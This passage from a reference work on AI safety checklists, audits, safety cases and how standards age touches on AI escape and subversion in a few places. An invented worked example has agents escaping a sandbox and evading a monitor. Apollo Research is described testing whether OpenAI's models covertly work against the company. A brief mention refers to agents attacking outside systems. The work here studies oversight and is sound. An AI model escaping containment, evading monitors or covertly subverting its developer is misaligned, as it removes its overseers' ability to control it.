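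Both assessors would still publish the same total, 14 out of 20. A reader who saw only the totals would think they agreed on every item, but the company would get conflicting advice on four of them.

The correction matters most when nearly all the marks are the same, as they are for many of SaferAI's items. Suppose each assessor marks a different two of the 20 items "yes." They agree that the framework lacks 16 of the items, or 80%, but disagree on all four that either of them marked "yes." Expected agreement is now 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

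SaferAI would need a weighted version of kappa, which treats a disagreement between scores of 10% and 25% as less serious than one between 0% and 75%. The Future of Life Institute would need a measure of agreement that works for more than two raters.

None of the three publications reports a figure for agreement between graders. Stelling and colleagues explain how they resolved disagreements but not how many there were. Their reviewers worked from scores a colleague had already given, so even a count of their corrections would not show what they would have decided independently. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives the panel's combined grades but not how much the seven reviewers differed. Alaga and colleagues had no real grades to compare, but they warn that different graders may reach inconsistent scores, and they suggest that anyone who surveys experts with the rubric could report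 the variance for each criterion.

Publishing the reasons for every mark, as SaferAI does, is a partial substitute, because a skeptical reader can check any decision. But checking enough decisions to learn how reliable the totals are takes a lot of work, and small disagreements can change the ranking. Anthropic got 75% for outside audits, although it limits them to whether staff followed the procedure. It also got 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's safety reports and is consulted on policy changes. A stricter assessor could reasonably give 50% for each, which would lower Anthropic's total by 1.25 percentage points and put it just behind OpenAI.

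Random differences like these partly cancel out over 65 items, but a consistently generous scorer raises the whole score. A different researcher made the first pass over risk governance, the dimension with by far the highest peer ceiling, and the later review concentrated on consistency between companies rather than between dimensions. Generous scoring could therefore explain some of governance's higher ceiling, but probably not much, because it would usually have raised the median too, and the median for governance is about the same as for risk treatment.

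SaferAI could test this with little work. Two researchers could independently score the same random tenth of the 780 pairings, or 78 marks. The team would then publish their kappa beside the ranking.

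## What a passed checklist does not show, and audits that look further

Suppose SaferAI ran that test and its two researchers agreed on all 78 marks. The marks would then be reliable, but only as descriptions of what companies have written. Microsoft's 50% for internal audit reflects one sentence in a document. A customer who takes it as a sign that Microsoft's models are safer is relying on three separate claims:

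- The document exists. Microsoft has published a framework that promises independent internal audit.
- The company follows the practice. Auditors examine the controls on its frontier models, and managers fix the faults they find.
- The practice lowers risk. Accidents and misuse are less likely than they would be without the auditors.

SaferAI's mark is evidence only of what a company's framework says. To find out whether the company follows the practice described there, an assessor needs records, such as recent audit reports and a list of faults that managers corrected. Even good records don't show whether the practice reduces risk, because staff can faithfully follow a procedure that achieves nothing. A low mark can also mislead, since a company with excellent internal auditors would get 0% if its framework never mentioned them.

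### Whether companies did what they promised

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines whether the companies kept these promises.

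The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, which gave 480 scores. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Some of the wording was too vague to score without further rules. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The researchers gave the point if a company named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection got this point.

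The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The company scores fit the 17% figure, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

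Scores on sharing information can depend heavily on how an indicator is worded. All 16 companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably dealt with information on risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

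Some points show even less. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Meta's point is evidence that it works with these organizations but doesn't show that children are safer overall.

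The study gives better evidence than SaferAI's ratings of whether companies follow their practices, because it counts what they report having done as well as what they promise. But it relies on the companies' own reports. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A company can therefore score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, since some might have red-teamed their models anyway.

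Unlike the scorecards discussed earlier, this one includes a figure for how often its scorers agreed. Two researchers independently scored every indicator "yes" or "no" and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), which the paper calls substantial agreement. If each researcher answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final scores, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, which is usually called moderate.

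### What surgeons learned from their checklists

Showing that a checklist lowers risk requires comparing the harm with and without it. This is hard for AI catastrophes, but hospitals can do it for operations, and two large studies of surgical checklists came to different results.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed eight hospitals in eight countries as they introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Its items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from 101 hospitals to compare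 the three months before each one adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (adjusted) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (adjusted) |

The changes in Ontario were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklists may have helped a little, but the data rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths seen in 2009.

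One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario didn't really use the checklist, even though hospitals reported very high compliance when the province required them to report it. The surgeon Lucian Leape considered this the most likely reason for the result in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the study. He argued that teams need training and time to adopt a checklist properly. In the 2009 study, researchers helped a local team at each hospital introduce the checklist, but the share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked still rose only from 34% to 57%.

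Another explanation is that Ontario had less room for improvement, because its death rate was already below the rate the eight hospitals reached with the checklist. In the 2009 study's four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The design of the 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, so any other improvements during the same months would look like effects of the checklist, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

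The explanations lead to different remedies. Hospitals need better training and observation if teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks, but more training will achieve little if teams did the checks and had little left to prevent. Ontario's compliance figures could not show which explanation was right, because they would have looked the same either way.

The comparison with AI has limits. A surgical team uses its checklist during the operation, when the conversation it prompts may prevent a mistake. An auditor usually arrives afterwards, so an audit helps only if the company changes something in response. Surgeons also know from long experience what goes wrong, and they don't face attackers looking for ways around their safeguards, as AI companies do.

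Above all, deaths after surgery are common enough to count, while AI catastrophes would probably be too rare. If each of twelve AI companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the industry could expect one about every eight years. A practice that halved the risk would stretch this to about 17 years, but it would take many decades to distinguish the improvement from luck. Developers can instead count smaller events, such as how often test agents get out of a sandbox or how many simulated attacks the filters stop. These counts show whether a safeguard works in tests. They are weaker evidence than data on catastrophes would be, but much stronger evidence than a compliance rate.

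### Four levels of assurance

Outside auditors can examine more than a company's documents if the company lets them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from audits of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They can rule out materially significant deception only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2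 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organizationally infeasible for now.

In an AAL-1 audit, for example, the company might hand over its internal audit plan, and the outside auditor would confirm that the plan covers the company's newest model. An AAL-2 auditor could interview the internal auditors, read their reports and check whether managers fixed the faults they found. The company could still have withheld an embarrassing report, and only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident that it had not.

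An assurance level rates the audit, not the company. A thorough AAL-2 audit may find that a developer's safeguards are poor, and that finding is more useful to a regulator than a favorable AAL-1 report. Readers could easily miss this distinction if companies advertise only the level.

Deeper access will not help if auditors only use it to fill in a form. Brundage and colleagues warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and measures, and to change the scope when they discover a problem. They also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it, since a well-tested model can still cause harm if an intruder steals it or a manager overrules the test results. They suggest an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Such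 a body would matter most where auditors have a reason to be lenient, such as being paid by the companies they audit.

### Auditors inside the company

Outside auditors may visit for a few weeks, while an internal audit unit can follow up its findings all year. Gomez and colleagues divide the work such a unit could do into three layers, which differ in cost, in how quickly their findings lose value and in how much they interfere with releases.

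| Layer | Example of what auditors would examine | Loss of value | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behavior | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether monitoring detects misuse in live operation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether staff can escalate a concern to someone with the power to stop a release | Slow | Low | Low |

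Governance audits are the cheapest but give the least direct evidence about a model's dangers. They can establish that a safety committee met and approved a release, but not that the test results it relied on were sound. Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they require scarce specialists and don't test whether someone could steal the weights. Gomez and colleagues think that covering all three layers gives the most durable assurance, because work in one layer can reveal or make up for a weakness in another. Combining them costs the most, although the auditors can share evidence and schedule their work around important releases.

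The layers also need different audit schedules. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year could release three models between audits. Reviewing a safety committee's powers annually may be enough, but checks on safeguards against misuse would have to happen around each release, or continuously where software can do part of the work.

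Outside firms are more independent than auditors who work for the company, but giving them technical access creates security risks, including a greater risk that sensitive material leaks. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The company could give each specialist access only to what the task requires, for a limited time or in a closed environment.

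Such a unit could produce good evidence on whether the company follows its own rules, and its model-level work would provide some evidence on whether the safeguards reduce risk. But it reports to the board, so its influence depends on whether the board is willing to overrule the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues note earlier concerns about whether auditors can stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. The public may also never see the findings, so outsiders would still need an external audit to learn whether the internal one is any good.

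### An argument instead of a list

A safety case requires the developer to explain why a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training, as well as deployment, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

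An assessor using a checklist marks each item separately and may then average the marks, so a strong item can make up for a weak one. In a safety case, each piece of evidence supports a particular step in the argument, and the conclusion can fail if one step does. The developer also has to explain why the steps together are enough to support the conclusion.

Suppose a developer wants to show that agents in a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It has decided to accept harm in at most one run in 1,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

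| Step in the argument | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes the sandbox in one run in 100 | One escape in 100 trial runs | With so few trials, the true rate could be about 5% |
| If an agent escapes, a monitor stops it before it does harm in 19 cases out of 20 | The monitor caught 190 of 200 recorded escapes | The recorded agents were less capable than the new model |
| An agent therefore causes harm in one run in 2,000, which is within the limit | 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 | The calculation assumes that an agent's ability to escape has no bearing on its ability to avoid the monitor |

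This developer would pass both items on a checklist that covers sandboxing and monitoring separately. The safety case exposes an assumption that neither item covers, that the monitor works as well on agents that escape the sandbox as on other agents. An agent that is good enough at finding weaknesses to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the agents that escape, harm occurs in one run in 200, five times the limit. A reviewer who spots this can ask for tests with a more capable agent or for another safeguard.

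Apollo Research is examining a real set of claims like this at OpenAI, about whether the company's models could covertly work against its intentions. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors on 16 November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims support each other. For example, if the reasoning could go undetected, the absence of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence that the models had made none.

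### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

In its September 2026 guidelines for training runs, published after the summer's incidents, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", an ideal it has not yet reached. It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. For now, it offers guidelines on what a safety case should include.

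Some of the recommendations are specific enough to audit. The Indian Express reports that developers should track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, set thresholds that would block the run, and store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter. An alert system should be able to pause a run automatically. The blogger thezvi also lists organizational steps in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff should set out in advance how a run could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve it.

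thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but adds, "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern." In his view, a developer could do everything on the list and still not have an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a fair criticism of the guidelines taken alone, because a developer could follow each of them without ever explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does present them as parts of a future safety case, though, and one of them deals with whether the account of remaining risk is complete.

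By November, OpenAI was using safety cases routinely. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports the company as saying that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. In its update of 18 November, OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes and says that its requirements slow model releases. At each stage, from research to public release, it evaluates whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

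Judging the protections together is clearly better than checking them one by one, but the requirement for every research job could still become a formality. A company that runs thousands of similar jobs will be tempted to reuse one approved text, even when a new model has made the text's assumptions false.

The outside assessors can check some of this. ITPro reports that they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and access to the monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. This goes well beyond reading a framework, but thezvi points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo cannot publish what it learns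 from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

### Why the alternatives still need lists

Safety cases, deep audits and internal audit all depend on people who can recognize a bad argument. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but it also lists open research questions about how to write and use them. A developer writes its own case and usually wants a favorable conclusion, so the case can miss serious dangers. For example, a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official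 *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

Expert judgment also takes a lot of labor. Apollo is committing six people for four months, or up to 24 person-months, to four claims about one company. SaferAI needed only four researchers for all twelve companies, and although its results are shallower, readers can compare them. Readers could hardly compare twelve safety cases if each company chose its own claim, limit and method. A regulator could make comparison easier by prescribing the main claim and the acceptable level of risk, and leaving each company to make its own argument. The regulator would then have to set the risk tolerance, which experts have so far left open.

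Lists are still useful inside the argument. A reviewer judging whether 200 recorded escapes are good evidence could borrow questions, such as which safeguards were active, from STREAM, the checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. A safety case also needs a list of the hazards it covers, because the example above could be flawless and still not address the risk of an employee copying the model.

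If a standard includes the item "the developer has a safety case," an assessor could tick it after finding a document with the right title, which would show only that the document exists. A better item would require an independent reviewer to try to refute the case, and the developer to answer every objection in writing before the training run or release. An assessor without the expertise to judge the argument could at least check whether the objections were specific, the answers addressed them, and the developer changed anything as a result.

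## How a standard falls behind the systems it covers

Drafters write a checklist with particular systems, risks and tests in mind. A version is stale when those have changed but assessors still use the old text. Safety cases have the same problem. If a reviewer accepts one in June and the developer trains the model further in July, the argument may no longer hold.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. It supports this with examples of AI systems that changed quickly, not a study of standards that failed. The claim is convincing for checklist items about what a model can do, but too strong for items about how a company is organized. For example, an internal audit unit that reports to the board remains just as useful when the models change.

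### Five ways of aging

A standard can fall behind when the systems it covers become a different kind of system. Manheim and colleagues recall that people first assumed models that only output text couldn't carry out multi-step projects. That was correct until early 2023, when AutoGPT and similar programs linked several instances of a language model so that they could pursue a plan together. The models hadn't changed, but an auditor who had judged one of them safe because it could only chat would have been wrong within months because of software that the developer didn't write. Policies were slow to adjust. Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, although AutoGPT was already several months old. By 2026 models could browse the web, run code and operate computers, so a checklist that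 covers only a model's text output would miss many of its actions.

Capabilities can also overtake a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for AI that automates AI research, and it can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

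Within one week in November 2026, three documents gave different answers on whether this threshold had been met. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Four days after METR's report, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on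 the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

An assessor would struggle to use an item built on this threshold. Version 3.4 has no higher threshold for AI research, so once models cross this one, the item no longer helps distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The wording leaves it unclear whether that requirement applies yet, because the November decision concerned expected progress, not a particular model.

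A third kind of aging occurs when someone replaces a test or document that the standard cites. Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath, for example, so a checklist item that names the original set would point to problems with known errors. Documents also change, sometimes for reasons other than changes in AI. NIST is rewriting its AI Risk Management Framework, and in the online edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it notes that the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A checklist that cites the framework without a version number could lose those topics even if its drafters change nothing. If it cites version 1.0, it will keep them but point to a text that NIST no longer maintains.

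The company under audit can also rewrite the policy that a checklist item refers to. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. An assessor then had nothing to examine for an item about how the company would carry out such a pause.

A certificate can stay valid after a new edition of the standard replaces the one it was issued under. For example, a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, came out in October 2022, but companies could keep certificates issued under the 2013 edition until the end of October 2025. The new edition added 11 controls, including one on the use of cloud services. In mid-2025, a company could therefore still show a customer a valid certificate from an audit that had not covered those controls.

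The closest equivalent at a frontier developer is the outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a review completed in March would have been four versions behind by mid-July. Most of the changes were small, and the number of versions is a poor measure of how outdated such a review is. But two of the later versions changed the threshold for automated research, and another changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

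Reviews of individual models age even faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had trained at least two newer internal models.

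### Which items last

Anthropic's changelog is useful evidence on which items last, because it records nearly three years of changes to one policy.

| Kind of item | Example from Anthropic's policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named officer oversees the policy | Kept since the first version in 2023 |
| Schedule | A full assessment after a set period of improvements to a model | Three months in 2023, six months from October 2024 |
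| Test method | Using 1% of computing power to bring out a model's abilities | Dropped after 13 months |
| Threshold | AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Added in October 2024 and changed four times by July 2026 |

Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that new research could make particular methods outdated. It later took a similar view of safeguards, calling it "overly rigid" to list the specific controls that future models will need. One company's record cannot establish how fast every standard ages. The order in the table is still plausible for other developers, because new models can change what a test score means but rarely change who should be in charge.

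Drafters can leave an item like "Keep an incident log" unchanged for years, because it applies to both chatbots and agents, but they need to review the definition of an incident whenever the systems change. Before the summer of 2026, a developer could have kept a careful log of attacks on its own systems without having a category for attacks that its agents made on someone else's.

A checklist item can last because it is vague. "Take appropriate precautions" will never go out of date, since it names no specific precaution that a new model could make obsolete. A numerical threshold goes out of date sooner, but everyone can see when it does. Drafters should therefore accept some short-lived items, as long as they date them and plan to replace them.

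How soon a numerical item becomes outdated depends partly on what it measures. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These self-reports may well be exaggerated, but a threshold of doubled productivity would probably still have been crossed long before one of doubled progress, since METR's estimate of the speedup in progress is 1.9, just short of double. Anthropic warns in its policy against confusing the two, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

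### How far capability moves between revisions

How much AI changes during a standard's revision interval, the time between two versions, depends on the measure. The most widely cited measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates fall between the two. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June.

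If capability doubles every T months, it grows over a revision interval of t months by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/T)

The figures below are this reference's own arithmetic, not a published forecast.

| Revision interval | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks when a standard comes out. If that length doubles every four months, the best model could handle tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes after three months, and eight hours after a year. If it doubles every seven months, the best model would reach about three hours and 20 minutes after a year. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would reach about 17 hours.

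The formula can also be used to set a revision schedule. A drafter who wants capability to grow no more than fourfold (two doublings) between versions has to revise the standard every eight months at the faster rate in the table, or every 14 months at the slower one. Some bodies revise quarterly, which would keep growth below a factor of two at either rate.

A model that can work eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the model can access, who uses it and how good the safeguards are. Longer tasks barely affect a checklist item on board oversight, but they could make an item unworkable if it assumes a person can read everything an agent does. The three-year row is the least reliable because the trend could slow or speed up.

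METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that assuming a constant doubling time may be too optimistic for drafters. The study measures benchmark scores, not task length, so its result cannot go into the formula. But if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a year between versions now covers as much change as about 23 months did at the old pace (18 to 34 months across the confidence interval). A standards body could keep to its annual schedule and still fall further behind. Outsiders can check only part of this evidence, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

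### The general standards in late 2026

The general standards that companies already use have much longer revision intervals than those in the calculation.

| Document | Main text | Later additions | Next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 criteria | 2017 | Updated guidance on applying the criteria (2022) | When the AICPA decides |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Profile for generative AI (July 2024), with others in preparation | Still in progress in August 2026 |
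| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Separate requirements for certifiers (2025) | Review due within five years of publication |

SOC 2 has the oldest text, but its main weakness for AI is what its criteria leave out. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In 2022 the AICPA updated the "points of focus" that help auditors apply the criteria, but left the criteria unchanged. An auditor can use the criteria to check who has access to a model's weights, much as for any valuable file. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, comes closest to covering the model's own behavior. But no criterion specifically covers whether users can get around a model's safeguards or whether an agent might evade its monitor.

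NIST has added supplementary documents to its framework without changing the core. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the generative AI profile, which came 18 months after the framework, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST has also drafted a profile on cybersecurity and AI and is preparing sets of security controls for AI systems. It can publish such additions without revising the whole framework, so guidance on a new kind of system arrives sooner. But an assessor has to piece together the current advice from several documents, some of them drafts.

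The core of NIST's framework takes longer to revise. NIST intends to review it regularly, and in the 2023 text it promised a review with formal public input by 2028. The White House told NIST to remove three topics in July 2025, and the revision was still unfinished 13 months later. Removing those topics will not make the framework better suited to AI agents.

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by 2028. The text should age slowly, because its requirements concern how an organization manages AI rather than what a model can do. A company that follows the standard would update its risk assessment when it moves from chatbots to agents. An auditor can check that the company did so, but the standard gives little help in judging whether the new assessment is right. Certificates usually last three years, with periodic checks in between,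 so one issued at the end of 2026 could still be valid after the 2028 review.

### When the audited policy changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compare it with the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table uses their comparison to show what would happen to a checklist written for version 2.2.

| What the item checks | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
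|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Implied, with an exception if competitors were less careful | Removed |
| Safeguards for future models | Two levels ahead | One level ahead |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a future level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Showing that risks are acceptable once AI can do a junior researcher's job | A required "affirmative case" | Both the threshold and the requirement removed |

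Williams and Freund say that safeguards already in place did not get weaker. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The policy also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding public goals. An assessor using the 2025 items would record the losses but give no credit for these additions.

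When a company drops something that a checklist item covers, the assessor can mark the item "not applicable" or score it 0%. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted items, and a company gets 20% for a weakly worded promise to pause and averages 60% on the other nine, for a total of 56%. If the company deletes the promise, marking the item "not applicable" raises the total to 60%, while scoring it 0% lowers the total to 54%. Scoring it 0% is better for anything a developer could still promise, since otherwise a company could improve its score by deleting its weakest commitments. "Not applicable" makes sense only when the item depends on a company's own label, such as "ASL-4" (one of Anthropic's old safety levels), and in that case the drafters should rewrite the item.

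Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were still running when more powerful models became available. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites an assessment by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat the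 purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund also argue in Anthropic's favor that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. That is true, but it is also a warning to auditors, because a voluntary commitment lasts only until the company approves a new version.

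The critics' main objection is that the change removes a deterrent. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought far more public scrutiny than publishing a report that admits high risk. They worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding new reports, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a blunter charge from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly decisions it had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

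Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the policy, particularly because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. Their reasoning about the pause is persuasive, but the collective action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few other firm commitments. As Williams and Freund suggest, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, and neither promise would have put it far behind a competitor.

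Checklist items about the new Roadmap goals can also become obsolete, sometimes because the company has met the goal. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. The deadline was January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap 13 days later. An item on progress toward that goal would now have nothing to assess, like the item on pausing, although in this case the company says it did the work. An assessor needs the archived version to tell the two situations apart.

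At the end of November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. The decision weakens the claim that the company would never slow down without a binding promise. But a checklist based on version 3.0 would have given no reason to expect the pause, and the company can end it without breaking any commitment that an auditor could cite.

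## How standards are revised and what frequent revision costs

A standards body that updated its checklist once a year would have missed most of the five policy versions that Anthropic issued between February and July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that certifies and insures AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 and revises it every quarter. This makes AIUC-1 the best available case for judging the benefits and drawbacks of frequent revision.

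AIUC-1 certifies agents that a company has deployed, such as a customer service agent that can issue refunds, but not frontier developers or the models they train. AIUC argues that an assessment of the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control. Likewise, a certificate for a refund agent gives no evidence about how the developer contained the underlying model during training.

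### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

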